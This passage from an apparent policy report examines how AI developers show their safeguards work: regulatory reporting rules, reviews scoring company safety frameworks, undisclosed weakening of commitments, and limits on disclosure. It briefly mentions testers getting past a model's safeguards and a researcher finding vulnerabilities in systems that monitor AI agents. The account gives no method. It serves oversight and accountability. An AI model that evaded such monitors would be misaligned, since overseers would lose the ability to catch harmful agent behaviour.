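| DSA, Article 37 | Auditors check compliance | No set measure | Auditors could test it but rarely have |
| DSA, Article 42 | Extra reporting by the largest services | No set measure of whether moderation reduces risk | Risk reports could include it but rarely do |
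| EU code of practice | Description of how the developer manages risk | No set measure | Serious incidents, and a justification of the remaining risk |
| SB 53 | Description of how the developer manages risk | No set measure | Critical incidents, and a description of how the developer judges adequacy |

Incident reports give the clearest information about outcomes under these rules, but they cover only failures. A serious incident can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, while a year without one does little to prove it, as with Herley's weak password.

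OpenAI has called for changes to SB 53, including a requirement to monitor advanced models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Such monitoring could catch dangerous behaviour before release. But if developers had to show only that they did the monitoring, this would be another requirement that covers activity rather than what it prevented.

### What reviews of safety frameworks found

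Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54%, so existing practices could close much of the gap.

The researchers looked for *key control indicators*, which are measurable signs of whether a safeguard works. A framework might state, for instance, that once a model can help a novice build a weapon, its safeguards must withstand 100 hours of attacks by expert testers. The company would have to explain why 100 hours is enough and stop development or deployment if its safeguards fell short. The median score for these indicators was 17%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without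 such a limit, even an accurate measurement of a safeguard can't show that the safeguard is good enough.

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. But Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised in writing, so a company's actual safeguards may be better or worse than its framework suggests.

A company can also change the standard it is judged by. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. The accounts either omitted 64% of the material changes or described them too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. When vague mentions counted as disclosure, the figure was 30%. Three-quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to disclose these than changes that strengthened one.

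An AI system did the initial coding, and no second person coded the changes independently of Zhu, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. Even so, vaguer commitments can make audits easier to pass. If a framework requires a filter to stop 95% of test attacks and the company lowers this to "most", a filter that stops 60% would fail an audit under the old version and pass under the new one. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification, but Zhu points out that a general justification needn't list each commitment that changed.

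### Reasons for withholding detail

OpenAI says the safeguards section of its GPT-6 Astra card summarizes an internal report and leaves out information that could help attackers. Its safety advisers and leadership used the full report when they decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to keep the filter's exact rules and unpatched weaknesses secret, but a much weaker reason to withhold a false alarm rate or a confidence interval. An attacker would learn little from either, especially since OpenAI has already published the filter's recall and disclosed that UK AISI got past the safeguards.

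Charnock and colleagues list other concerns about disclosure: competitors could learn trade secrets, evidence of weak safeguards could damage a company's reputation, and reports take work. They write about models that companies use internally, but the same concerns apply to public chatbots. They expect most of the work to go into setting up the reporting, with later reports taking less. That may be too optimistic for evidence of prevention, since each report requires reviewers to read new samples and testers to find new attacks.

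Privacy can make a safeguard harder to check, even for the company that runs it. OpenAI has previewed a system for business customers that looks for serious abuse without letting its staff see the conversations. The system discards the data after analysis and keeps only narrowly defined signals about any abuse it detects. An auditor can therefore count the signals but can't reread the conversations to check whether the signals were correct. OpenAI could reduce this problem by testing the system on planted conversations, or by asking some customers to let reviewers check a sample of their conversations.

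For most of the other concerns, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors in confidence. They think developers have little incentive to mislead in such reports, because a written record could later expose them. The risk of exposure may deter false statements, but it does less to prevent readers from misunderstanding true ones, such as OpenAI's tenfold increase in blocks. Mandatory publication may also lead a company to investigate less thoroughly, because it would have to publish what it finds.

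David Rein, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had confidential access to some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. He spent three weeks attacking them and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor who only reviewed the systems' alerts would probably have missed these vulnerabilities.
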